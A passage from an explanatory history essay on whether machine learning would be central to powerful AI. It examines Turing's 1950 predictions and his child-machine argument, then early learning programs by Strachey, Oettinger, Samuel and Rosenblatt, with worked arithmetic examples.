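# Would machine learning be central to powerful AI? The early predictions, how they were judged and how they turned out

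## Turing's predictions and the terms needed to judge them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking. Its researchers have long disagreed about whether to write out, rule by rule, what a machine should do or to use machine learning, in which data, feedback or experience sets the machine's behaviour. The British mathematician Alan Turing weighed both approaches before the field had a name, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), published in the philosophy journal *Mind*. He imagined a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and he predicted four things: how people would build it, what equipment it would need, how well it would do by about 2000, and how people would by then talk about machines.

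### The four predictions

Turing can fairly be read as expecting teaching to be the practical route to a thinking machine. He thought the obstacle was mainly one of programming. After estimating that about sixty people might write the whole program by hand in fifty years, he remarked, "Some more expeditious method seems desirable." He then described writing a simple initial program, the child machine, and bringing it to adult ability by teaching. He introduced the idea as a question (why not simulate the child's mind instead of the adult's?), although a few pages later he wrote as if teaching were the settled plan. Commentators often attribute to him the stronger claim that a thinking machine will have to be taught, which he never made.

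Turing's prediction about resources covers storage and speed. He expected a storage capacity of "about 10^9" to be enough for a machine to play the imitation game well, and said he would be surprised if it needed more, "at any rate against a blind man". He added the qualification because he believed that the brain uses most of its storage for visual impressions. He gave no unit, but he defined storage capacity as the logarithm to base two of the number of different states a machine can be in. Each extra binary digit (bit) doubles that number, so the figure is in bits, and 10^9 bits are 125 million bytes. The computer then running at Manchester had a capacity of about 165,000 bits. Popular accounts usually leave out the prediction about speed. Turing thought it probably unnecessary to make the machines any faster, because their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve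 cells.

His prediction about performance depends on the rules of what he called the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. It starts as a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper he restated the question with a man in the woman's place, and scholars still argue over whether the machine should pretend to be a woman or simply a person. Most people now assume it should pretend to be a person. In the familiar form, which Diane Proudfoot describes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the interrogator talks to a computer and a human at the same time, on almost any subject,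 and must judge which is which. The machine is allowed to deceive the interrogator. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, receives the answer 105621, which is too low by 100, the kind of mistake a person might make.

Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time" it would be possible to program computers to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Interrogator accuracy is the share of rounds in which the interrogator correctly picks out the human, and the win rate is the share in which the interrogator picks the machine instead. The two add up to 100 per cent, so Turing was predicting a win rate of at least 30 per cent. A machine could meet this prediction even if interrogators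 did a good deal better than chance, since blind guessing would give a win rate of 50 per cent.

Graham Oppy and David Dowe, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, separate this prediction from the test itself. An experimenter can change the percentage, the five minutes and the number of exchanges. Turing fixed them only for his forecast about the end of the century, so seventy per cent was never a pass mark for the test. Oppy and Dowe also point out that a claim about an average interrogator's chances needs a reasonably large number of trials, though Turing gave no figure. On the deadline, the philosopher Jack Copeland has objected that "about fifty years" does not mean exactly fifty, and that elsewhere Turing allowed at least a hundred years for an unrestricted version of the game. Oppy and Dowe reply that Turing's next prediction refers to "the end of the century",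 which supports a stricter reading of "about".

Turing next predicted that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". He considered the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", so he was predicting how people would talk, and the prediction could come true whether or not any machine played the imitation game well.

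Turing offered all of this as conjecture and admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. In an introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, Copeland quotes Turing's friend, the logician Robin Gandy, who thought Turing meant the paper more as "propaganda" than as a deep contribution to philosophy. According to Gandy, Turing wanted philosophers and scientists to take computers seriously as more than calculators.

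### "100 MB and 30 per cent of judges"

Popular summaries tend to shorten the predictions about resources and performance to a phrase like this one. The storage figure comes from dividing 10^9 bits by eight, which gives 125 megabytes (MB), and rounding down to 100. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *What did Turing think?*, gives 128 MB, which is 2^30 bits, the power of two closest to 10^9. Turing wrote "about", so the differences between these three figures don't matter. An October 2014 copy of Wikipedia's *Turing test* is wrong, though, because it gives 10 gigabytes, eighty times Turing's number.

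The "30 per cent of judges" is the complement of Turing's 70 per cent, but the two measure different things when each judge plays more than once. Turing gave the chance that an average interrogator makes the right identification, which is a rate over rounds of the game. Suppose ten judges play ten rounds each and get thirty of the hundred wrong. If every judge was wrong three times, the machine fooled all ten at some point. If three judges were wrong every time and the others never were, it fooled only three. Turing's measure is 70 per cent in both cases. The word "fooled" also leaves out the human competitor in Turing's game. A judge who chats with one hidden partner and decides that it is a person has not chosen a machine over a real human.

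The same Wikipedia copy summarised Turing's prediction about method as saying that machine learning would be "an important part of building powerful machines". The word "powerful" goes beyond what Turing forecast, because his proposal concerned a machine for the imitation game. The broader claim does fit the hope he expressed at the end of the paper, that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", but he gave no date or numbers for it.

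### Hand-written programs and programs that learn

In a hand-written program, people state the rules and knowledge explicitly. For example, a programmer might write a rule that forecasts rain if the air pressure has fallen since noon. With machine learning, the programmer instead supplies ten years of weather readings, a record of whether it rained the day after each one, and a procedure that adjusts the program until its forecasts fit that record. The program may well end up with something equivalent to the pressure rule, even though nobody wrote it.

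Turing asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules fully describe how it will behave. He answered that the rules governing learning stay fixed, while the rules that change are more modest in scope and hold only for a time. He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. In the weather example, the adjusting procedure never changes, but the weight given to pressure does. Every learning program therefore contains a hand-written part, and the two approaches differ in where the knowledge comes from.

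Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit statements and reasons over them with stated rules. In an example from Turing's paper, a machine holds the statement that everything its teacher says is true. When the teacher tells it to do its homework, the machine combines the instruction with that statement and starts the homework. Symbolic programs are mostly written by hand, but Turing allowed that such a machine might arrive at some of its statements itself, by induction from experience.

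A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. For example, a single unit might forecast rain from two inputs. The first is 1 if the pressure is falling and 0 if not, and the second is 1 if the evening sky is clear and 0 if not. The unit multiplies each input by a strength, adds the results and forecasts rain if the total exceeds 0.5. Suppose the strengths are 0.4 for falling pressure and −0.6 for a clear sky. On a cloudy evening with falling pressure, the total is 0.4, so the unit forecasts a dry day, but it rains. Training then raises the first strength, say to 0.8, and the unit now forecasts rain in those conditions. If the pressure is falling but the sky is clear, the total is 0.2, so it still forecasts a dry day. Each number that training can adjust is called a parameter. This unit has two, or three if training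 can also change the threshold of 0.5, while large modern networks have billions.

### What "central" could mean

The claim that learning is central to powerful AI can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The strongest claim about the alternatives is that learning is necessary, meaning that no hand-written program could reach the same level. One hand-written program that did well in the imitation game would refute the claim for that task. Decades without such a program make the claim more plausible but cannot prove it, because the failures might be due to too little effort or the wrong design.

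A different claim is that learning is the main source of ability in the systems people have actually built. If so, a system would lose most of its skill without what it learned from data, even if people wrote other important parts of it. Researchers can sometimes test this directly by removing a component and measuring how much worse the system performs.

Another view is that learning is sufficient, meaning that a general learning procedure with enough data and computing power will produce powerful AI without hand-written knowledge of the subject. Every learning system includes some hand-written code, as the weather program did, so the dispute is over whether people must also supply facts, rules or reasoning methods for the task.

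A chess program might learn to judge positions from millions of games but look ahead with a search procedure that its programmers wrote. If its play gets far worse without the learned judgement, learning is a main source of its strength. If its play also gets far worse without the search, learning alone was not enough for this program. Neither result shows whether a wholly hand-written program could have played as well.

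Turing's text best fits the claim that learning would be the main source of a machine's ability. He did not quite hold that learning was necessary, since he wrote that sixty programmers "might accomplish the job" by hand if they wasted nothing. He also did not commit to the view that learning was sufficient, since he left open whether the child machine should be as simple as possible or should start with a complete system of logical inference and a store largely full of definitions and propositions.

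### A short chronology

- 1950: Turing's paper appears in *Mind*. A number of digital computers are already in working order.
- 1956: A summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire launches artificial intelligence as a research field under that name.
- 1969: Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publish *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what simple neural networks cannot compute. Interest in such networks falls away over the following years, though historians disagree about how far the book was to blame.
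- 1980s: Companies invest in expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularise backpropagation, a procedure for working out how to adjust the parameters of a neural network with several layers.
- 2012: AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and many researchers turn to large networks.
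- 2022: The American company OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a conversational program based on a large language model, which is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then usually undergoes further training on feedback.
- 2026: Large language models remain at the core of the leading AI companies' general-purpose products. Researchers formally publish a randomised, three-party version of Turing's game with such models in the machine's seat.

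## Turing's argument that a thinking machine must be taught

Turing's case for teaching starts with an estimate of how long people would need to write a thinking machine's program by hand. Turing gave it only a few lines, in the last section of his 1950 paper, and did not set it out formally. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. A machine needs about 10^9 bits of storage to play the imitation game well.
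2. People would have to fill that storage by writing program.
3. One programmer writes about 1,000 digits of program a day, which was Turing's own rate.
4. So about sixty people, working steadily for fifty years, might finish the job if they never had to throw anything away.
5. A faster method is therefore desirable, and teaching a simple machine might be one.

Turing didn't state the second step, but his estimate depends on it. Sixty people writing every day for fifty years would produce 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 digits, or about 1.1 × 10^9, which is almost exactly the storage he thought the game required. Presumably he started from the storage, calculated that 10^9 digits would take 55 people writing about 18 million digits each over fifty years, and rounded up to sixty. He didn't say whether the thousand digits a day were binary or decimal, but the close match suggests binary.

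The storage estimate is therefore a premise of his case for learning, as well as a prediction in its own right. If it changes, the labour changes in proportion:

| Storage to fill | Where the figure comes from | Work at 1,000 bits a day | People needed to finish in fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^7 bits | What Turing thought practicable with the equipment of 1950 | 27 person-years | 1 |
| 10^9 bits | His estimate for the imitation game | 2,700 person-years | 55 |
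| 10^10 bits | The lowest estimate he gave for the brain | 27,000 person-years | 550 |
| 10^15 bits | The highest estimate he gave for the brain | 2.7 billion person-years | 55 million |

One determined programmer could write a program of 10^7 bits in a single career, so nobody would need a faster method, but a program of 10^15 bits could not be written by hand.

### Weak points in the estimate

Turing had little evidence for his estimate of 10^9. He leaned towards the lower estimates of the brain's capacity and believed that the higher types of thinking used only a very small fraction of it, but he cited no measurements. If his estimate was too low, his case for teaching is stronger, because a larger program would take even longer to write.

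The assumption that people would have to write every digit is harder to defend. Turing noted that the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica had a capacity of 2 × 10^9, twice his figure for the game. A typist could copy that existing text into a machine's store without composing any of it. A machine also needs room for intermediate results, which it generates itself. And a short program can do complicated things. Turing described one on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage, about a day's work at his rate, and returned a sixteen-figure number for any sixteen-figure number it was given. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a number they hadn't tried. So the size of the store is at best a rough guide to how much people would have to write.

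Turing's rate of a thousand digits a day dates from a time when programmers wrote in a code close to the machine's own. He did not consider that better tools for programmers might be the faster method. Languages that turn one line into many machine instructions came into use within the decade. On the other hand, his estimate of sixty people leaves no time for mistakes, days off or fitting their work together. With 250 working days a year, he would have needed eighty people.

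Even at face value, the total isn't prohibitive, since a company with 3,000 programmers does that much work in a year. Turing's estimate is a reason to think that teaching would take less work, but it can't show that a hand-written program would fail.

An earlier passage in Turing's paper supports a better argument for teaching, although he never used it this way. He explained that to make a machine copy a person at some complex operation, one has to ask the person how it is done and then translate the answer into instructions. This works for long division, but few people can explain how they recognise a joke. Turing's estimate assumes that the programmers always know what to write next, but for much of conversation they would have nothing to translate, however many of them there were.

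The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had raised a related point at a seminar in Manchester in October 1949. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) reports from the minutes that Polanyi tried to separate the formal rules of a logical system from the informal rules that determine how people behave. He was arguing that machines could not represent the mind. But if people can't state the informal rules, this is mainly a problem for programs that need someone to state them, and much less of a problem for a machine that learns them from examples.

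### The child machine

Turing's alternative started from the three things he thought shaped an adult mind: its initial state at birth, its education, and experience other than education. Programmers could write the initial state and leave the rest to teaching and experience. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped the mechanism was little enough that people could easily program something like it. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child.

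Most of the saving comes from that last assumption. If a child's education takes one teacher twenty years of full-time work, that is 20 person-years, compared with 2,700 for writing everything by hand. However, Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would have to teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. About 135 complete childhoods would use up the saving, although an experimenter could presumably give up on a poor learner early.

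Turing compared this process with evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Turing hoped the process would be quicker than evolution, partly because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages and an intelligent experimenter could do it faster. The experimenter also wouldn't have to wait for random mutations, because someone who had traced the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change that would improve it.

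The comparison with evolution raises a problem for the notebook picture, because evolution had a very long time to build mechanism into the child. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, or about six billion bits, six times Turing's estimate for the whole adult machine. Turing couldn't have known this in 1950, and the figure doesn't refute him, because much of the genome has little to do with the brain. But if a good child machine needs a lot of built-in mechanism, people have to write it, and teaching the machine saves them less work.

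Turing spent less time on the machine's lack of a body, which did not worry him much. It would have no legs, so it could not be asked to go out and fill the coal scuttle, and it might have no eyes. It would also need private tuition, because other children would make fun of it at school. He cited Helen Keller, the American author who became deaf and blind as a small child, as evidence that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

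### How much a pupil can learn from rewards and punishments

Turing thought that people could build some simple child machines that learn from rewards and punishments. He defined a punishment as a signal that makes the machine unlikely to repeat whatever happened shortly before it, and a reward as a signal that makes repetition more likely. Neither definition assumes that the machine has feelings.

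Turing argued that rewards and punishments can only be part of teaching because they carry so little information. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil can't receive more information than the total number of rewards and punishments. His example was "Casabianca", a poem by Felicia Hemans that British schoolchildren used to learn by heart. He said that a child who had to discover the text by playing Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", would end up very sore.

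Turing didn't work out the numbers for his example, but they can be estimated for a passage of 150 characters, a little more than one verse. Each character is one of 27 symbols (the 26 letters and the space). A pupil who knows no English has to treat all 27 as equally likely, so identifying each character takes log2 27, or about 4.755, bits, and the whole passage takes 150 × 4.755, or about 713, bits. A yes or no carries at most one bit, so the pupil needs about 713 signals, and roughly half of them will be blows.

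Even this assumes ideal questions that each halve the remaining possibilities, such as whether the letter comes before N. A pupil who guessed one symbol after another would need about fourteen signals per character, or 2,100 in all. One who had to recite the whole passage before hearing yes or no would face 27^150 possibilities. Knowing some English would help a great deal, since very few letters are plausible after "burnin".

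The same limit applies to the machine's whole education. A teacher using only rewards and punishments, for sixteen hours a day, would have to send more than two signals every second to supply 10^9 bits in twenty years. Graded rewards would help, since a mark from 1 to 16 can carry four bits, and the machine might learn a good deal from its own experience. Still, Turing had good reason to want other, "unemotional" channels of communication. The teacher would first use rewards and punishments to teach the machine to obey orders in some language, possibly a symbolic one, and would then send orders through these channels. To teach "Casabianca", the teacher could send the text with an order to repeat it.

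### Random trials and a teacher who can't see inside

A teacher can reward a machine only for something it has already done. Turing described learning as a search for a form of behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and he thought it wise to give the machine a random element to help with this search. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can start at 51 and count upwards, or pick numbers at random. Picking at random removes the need to keep track of earlier attempts, although one may try the same number twice. Counting upwards may mean going through an enormous block of numbers before reaching a solution.

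Counting works better in his own example. The only solution is 81, which someone counting up from 51 reaches on the 31st try, while random picks would take 149 tries on average. Random search does better when there are many solutions and nobody knows where they are. If one candidate in a hundred works, random picks find one after about a hundred tries, however the solutions are spread out. Turing preferred the random method because he thought that a very large number of forms of behaviour would probably satisfy a teacher.

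Turing also expected the teacher to know little about what was happening inside the machine, while still being able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Someone who uses a machine for calculations, by contrast, wants a clear mental picture of its state at every moment. Turing thought the teacher's ignorance made it strange to claim, as some critics did, that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do.

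Turing thought that teaching a machine, besides saving labour, would make it show human fallibility without special coaching. This would help it in the imitation game, where a machine that gave perfect answers would be easy to spot. He argued that learning never makes a process completely certain, because if it did, the machine could not unlearn it.

### What Turing left open

As an alternative to a machine that starts out blank, Turing considered building in a complete system of logical inference, so the machine would not have to learn logic. Its store would hold propositions of different status, including established facts, conjectures, proved theorems and statements from an authority.

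A machine with logic built in looks a lot like symbolic AI, but it would still have plenty to learn. At each stage of an argument, the rules of logic permit a very large number of next steps, and Turing thought the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. The machine could store advice about which step to choose as further propositions, for example that it should not use a method if another has proved quicker. The teacher might supply some of this advice, and the machine might work out the rest from experience.

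Turing was also undecided about what to teach the machine first. Many people favoured something very abstract, such as chess. Another option was to give the machine the best sense organs that money could buy and teach it to understand and speak English, by pointing at things and naming them as one does with a child. He said that people should try both.

In 1948, Turing thought that learning languages would be the most impressive thing a machine could do, but it seemed to him to depend too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible, so he stayed with chess. Gonçalves attributes Turing's later choice of conversation for the imitation game to critics he met in 1949. Polanyi dismissed chess because people can specify its rules, and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson treated speech as what distinguishes human intelligence from that of other animals.

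### How the idea developed between 1947 and 1951

Turing was thinking about learning machines several years before the paper in *Mind*. In February 1947 he lectured to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was designing at the National Physical Laboratory. *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004) calls this the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. FutureLearn's *Alan Turing and imitation* says he stressed the importance of a machine that could learn from experience and deal with human beings so that it might "adapt itself to their standards".

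He went into much more detail in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote for the Laboratory in 1948 and never published. In it he considered building a thinking machine by replacing a man's parts with machinery one at a time, but rejected the method as "altogether too slow and impracticable". He later made a similar complaint about writing the program by hand.

The report also introduced what Turing called unorganised machines, which are networks of simple units connected largely at random. In the basic version, each unit receives two signals and puts out 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. In another version, every connection has a switch that a trainer can set to carry a signal or cut it off, so training changes only the connections. These machines were early neural networks, although a switch is much cruder than the adjustable connection strengths in later ones. Turing thought that an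 infant's cortex was "an unorganised machine, which can be organised by suitable interfering training", so he already had the outline of his 1950 child machine. He also suggested a "genetical" search for good arrangements, which anticipated his later comparison with evolution.

Turing tried this kind of teaching on a machine he simulated on paper. When its instructions didn't cover a situation, the machine chose an action at random and recorded it provisionally. A "pain" signal cancelled the provisional entries, and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. He trained it into a universal machine, one that can carry out any computation given suitable instructions and enough storage, but he admitted that his technique was not close enough to the way people teach a child. Two years later, he mentioned that he had taught a child machine "a few things" by a method too unorthodox to count as a real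 success. Copeland, introducing a reprint of Turing's 1950 paper, thinks this probably refers to the paper machine, in which case the only experiment behind the proposal was done with pencil and paper.

In May 1951 Turing told BBC listeners that a suitably programmed digital computer would behave like a brain. At about the same time, he gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) to the '51 Society, a discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. He said that a teacher could probably speed up learning by choosing the machine's experiences, but that it would be easy to arrange them so that they automatically gave the machine a structure decided in advance. He considered this cheating, nearly as bad as hiding a person in the machine. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, places the remark about cheating in the BBC talk, but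 his 2024 article gives the correct source.

This kind of cheating would also defeat the purpose of teaching. A teacher who planned exactly what structure the lessons should produce would first have to work out that structure. Turing wanted to spare his sixty programmers that job.

Gonçalves draws a stronger conclusion from the warning and Turing's remark about fallibility. He says a machine qualifies for Turing's test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. This would rule out chatbots that rely on prepared tricks, but it's hard to reconcile with the 1950 paper. Turing's sixty programmers would have been writing a program solely for the imitation game, and he wrote that they might succeed. He also described teaching as a way of "preparing our machine for its part in the imitation game". In 1951 he condemned a narrower practice, passing off a finished design as something the machine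 had learned.

### The atomic pile and effects of scale

Gonçalves also credits Turing with foreseeing that machine learning systems would improve in characteristic ways once they passed certain thresholds of data and computing power. This claim rests on Turing's analogy with an atomic pile, as a nuclear reactor was then called. A neutron entering a pile from outside causes a disturbance, which dies away if the pile is below a critical size but otherwise grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds were "sub-critical", because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. In a smallish proportion, which he called "super-critical", one idea may grow into a whole theory. He then asked whether anyone could make a super-critical machine.

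The arithmetic of the analogy does involve a threshold, and a small improvement near it can have a very large effect. If each idea leads to r further ideas on average, one idea produces an expected total of 1 + r + r² + … ideas, including itself. That total is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99, and it has no limit once r reaches 1.

But Turing was talking about how many ideas a mind produces in response to one idea, while Gonçalves is talking about how well a trained system handles new cases as its builders add data and computing power. Turing varied the size of the atomic pile in his analogy but never said which feature of a machine corresponded to that size. It can hardly have been brain size, since he placed people on both sides of the threshold and human brains differ little in size. He was also replying to the objection that machines only do what people tell them,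 so his subject was originality. He admitted that the passage was not a convincing argument, calling it one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

Gonçalves cites no evidence for the modern half of the comparison either, and he warns that people tend to read too much into these effects. Researchers still disagree about whether such abilities appear suddenly or improve steadily and only look sudden on tests without partial credit. Turing had the general idea that a system's behaviour can change abruptly at a critical point, but he did not predict that larger learning machines would work better.

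Turing came closer to discussing scale in a letter to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley from about June 1951, which Gonçalves quotes. He told her that the difference between brains and machines was "largely a quantitative matter" and that a machine would probably need immensely more storage than anyone then had, possibly more than anyone ever would. But he was writing about calculating a brain's behaviour from its neurons, a much larger job than playing the imitation game. He also thought people might one day have enough storage and still not find the right program.

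## Researchers who expected learning machines to lead the field, 1951–1970

Turing tried his teaching method only with pencil and paper, but other people soon had learning programs running on computers. They hoped that learning would save programmers a lot of work, or supply abilities that nobody knew how to program. How far they succeeded depends partly on how much they still had to put in by hand.

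### Strachey and Oettinger

Christopher Strachey, then a schoolmaster at Harrow, wanted machines to learn. After Turing's BBC talk in May 1951, he wrote to Turing that the first thing to do was to get the machine to program itself from very simple and general data. That would have spared the sixty programmers Turing envisaged most of their work. Strachey began writing a draughts (checkers) program the same year, and by the summer of 1952 it could play a complete game on the Manchester computer. It looked a few moves ahead and compared the two sides' pieces, but Strachey had written all its rules himself, and it didn't improve with practice.

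Anthony Oettinger, an American at Cambridge, wrote programs that learned, for the university's EDSAC computer. One simulated a child on a shopping trip. When Oettinger asked for an article, the program tried eight imaginary shops at random until it found it, and stored some of the other goods each shop sold. The next time he asked for any of these, it went straight to the right shop. Another program was closer to Turing's pupil, because the operator trained its responses by signalling approval or disapproval. Oettinger suggested that the shopping program could hold its own in an imitation game restricted to questions about where to buy things. These programs proved that a computer could learn, but typing in the shops' goods would have been quicker than having the shopping program learn them.

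### Samuel's draughts program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, made a much stronger case. He started from a basic program that he called "quite similar" to Strachey's, had a learning version by 1955 and showed it on television in February 1956. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he explained that he chose draughts because its rules are simple but nobody can play it by calculating every possible line of play. He estimated that exploring the whole game would involve about 10^40 choices of move.

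The program scored a position by measuring several features of the board, such as how freely each side could move and who controlled the centre, multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. Suppose the machine is 2 ahead on mobility, which has a weight of 4, and 1 behind on control of the centre, which has a weight of 2. The score is 8 − 2, or 6.

To choose a move, the program normally looked at least three moves ahead, and further if captures were pending, up to a limit of twenty. It scored the positions it reached and worked backwards, assuming that the machine would always pick the move with the highest score and its opponent the one with the lowest. This gave the current position a backed-up score, which is usually more reliable than a score taken directly from the board because it reflects what is likely to happen next.

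Samuel used this difference in reliability to make the program learn. At each turn it compared the score it had saved at its previous move with the new backed-up score. If the saved score was 6 and the new one was 10, the saved score had been too low, so mobility, which raised the score, needed more weight, and control of the centre, which lowered it, needed less. The program kept a running record of how well each feature's contribution agreed with the direction of the error, and set the weights from that record rather than from a single comparison. The feature with the best record got the largest weight, and the others were scaled down from there. The program had 38 features to choose from and used 16 at a time. Those that kept doing badly went to the back of a reserve list, and others took their place.

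Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during a game, while Beta's stayed fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. Samuel meant this drastic change to free Alpha from a set of weights that no small adjustment could improve.

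Samuel kept the number of pieces out of this process and fixed the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good, because the program needed some indication of its goal. If he had reversed that rule, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" draughts, in which players aim to lose their pieces.

In the first series of 28 games, the program played extremely badly at first. Some fairly good amateurs who played it during the period of games 15 to 21 called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end people described it as a better-than-average player. Its learning was erratic, though. Samuel changed the procedure and ran another 28 games, in which Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses before. He warned that the two sets of results were not strictly comparable and that he had played too few games to show that the learning was completely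 stable.

He also tested rote learning, in which the program stored positions with the scores it had calculated by looking three moves ahead. If a stored position turned up three moves ahead in a later game, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 positions stored, it played very good openings but remained poor in the middle of the game. The version that adjusted its weights soon played a good middle game but had weak openings, and after 28 games it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner.

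Samuel claimed that a computer could learn to play checkers better than the person who wrote its program, and could do so in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. He also predicted that learning from experience would "eventually eliminate the need for much of this detailed programming effort". The first claim answers the objection that a machine can't have more skill than its programmer. His evidence for the prediction is weaker. By his own figures, only 650 of the program's roughly 6,800 instructions were for adjusting the weights it gave to different features of a position, so most of the work went into things the machine didn't learn. Samuel also had to supply the list of features himself, because he had no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own, and some of the ideas that expert players seemed to use had "eluded the writer's attempts at definition".

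The program became famous for winning a single game in 1962 against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut whom IBM presented as one of the best in the country. Specialists later rated him well below the leading players, and he won a rematch by post the following year. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, the two contenders for the world championship. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel described a better scoring method and a great improvement in play, but said the program was "still unable to outplay checker masters".

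Samuel had considered using a neural network. He thought rewarding and punishing a randomly connected network should lead to general-purpose learning machines, whereas his own method needed new programming for every task. But the networks people could build or simulate were tiny compared with those in animals, and he thought practical devices were a long way off.

### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, developed the perceptron, a neural network for recognising patterns. The US Navy began paying for the work in July 1957. Rosenblatt (1958) argued in *The Perceptron* that most earlier models of the brain relied on exact wiring diagrams, while the wiring of real brains is largely random at birth and differs from one animal to the next. He concluded that improving those models could never explain biological intelligence. In his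 theory, experience changes the connections between brain cells, and the changed connections then produce the right response without the brain storing pictures of what it has seen.

The perceptron had a grid of light sensors, a set of association units that each received signals from a random selection of sensors, and one or more response units. To teach it to tell squares from circles, the experimenter showed it examples and forced the correct response each time, which strengthened the association units that were active. A new square would probably activate many of the same units as earlier squares and so produce the same response.

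The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, saw why this was attractive. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he pointed out that one can define a square on a grid precisely and write a program to recognise it. Rosenblatt wanted a machine that could tell classes of things apart even if nobody knew beforehand how they differed. Good thought the difficulty in designing such machines was "expressing in conscious terms what is unconscious", since people recognise faces they couldn't draw. Samuel had met the same difficulty with his expert players.

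Rosenblatt's 1958 procedure strengthened active units whether or not the machine had made a mistake. Over the next few years he developed what is now usually called the perceptron rule, which changes the connection strengths only after an error. If the unit does not fire when it should, training adds 1 to the strength of every input that is on. If it fires when it should not, training subtracts 1 from those strengths. In symbols, each strength w becomes w + (t − y)x, where the input x, the unit's output y and the correct output t are each 0 or 1.

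Suppose a unit has two light sensors and should fire only when the left one is lit and the right one is dark. It fires if its total exceeds 0.5, and both strengths start at zero. (Training usually adjusts the threshold too, but this example doesn't need it.)

| Sensors lit | Total | Output | Correct output | Strengths afterwards (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, −1 |
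| Left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, −1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, −1 |
| Right | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1, −1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, −1 |

After three corrections, the unit gives the right answer in all four cases. By 1962 Rosenblatt and several mathematicians had proved that whenever some set of strengths gets every example right, the rule finds one after a finite number of corrections. Turing had hoped that a machine pupil could learn from rewards and punishments, and the proof provided a guarantee for a simple one. But it does not show whether suitable strengths exist for a given set of examples.

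### What the press said and what Rosenblatt wrote

In July 1958 the Navy demonstrated a simulated perceptron on an IBM 704 computer. After about fifty attempts, it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the eventual machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". A few days later the newspaper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

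Rosenblatt made bold predictions too. In *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton* (Rosenblatt, 1958), an article for his laboratory's magazine that summer, he wrote that people would soon see a machine that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". He thought that a perceptron could in principle read handwriting and respond to spoken commands. In the more distant future, he imagined automatic translators, machines that prepare abstracts of scientific papers, automatic pilots and a robot passenger that describes other worlds.

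However, he added that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation and that "we cannot expect practical applications in the immediate future". He thought the next stage might take two years or ten. He did not list reproduction or consciousness among the applications. *Perceptron*, by Dobson and Mosteirin, includes an interview in which he said the machine was not capable of love, hope or despair. The newspapers exaggerated, but his own predictions were already ambitious.

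The numbers in Rosenblatt's article were much more modest. He calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units for each response, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right 92 per cent of the time on shapes it had seen and 85 per cent on new ones. With unlimited training, both figures would converge on 88.7 per cent, so doing better would require more units. He said simulations had confirmed the main predictions of his theory.

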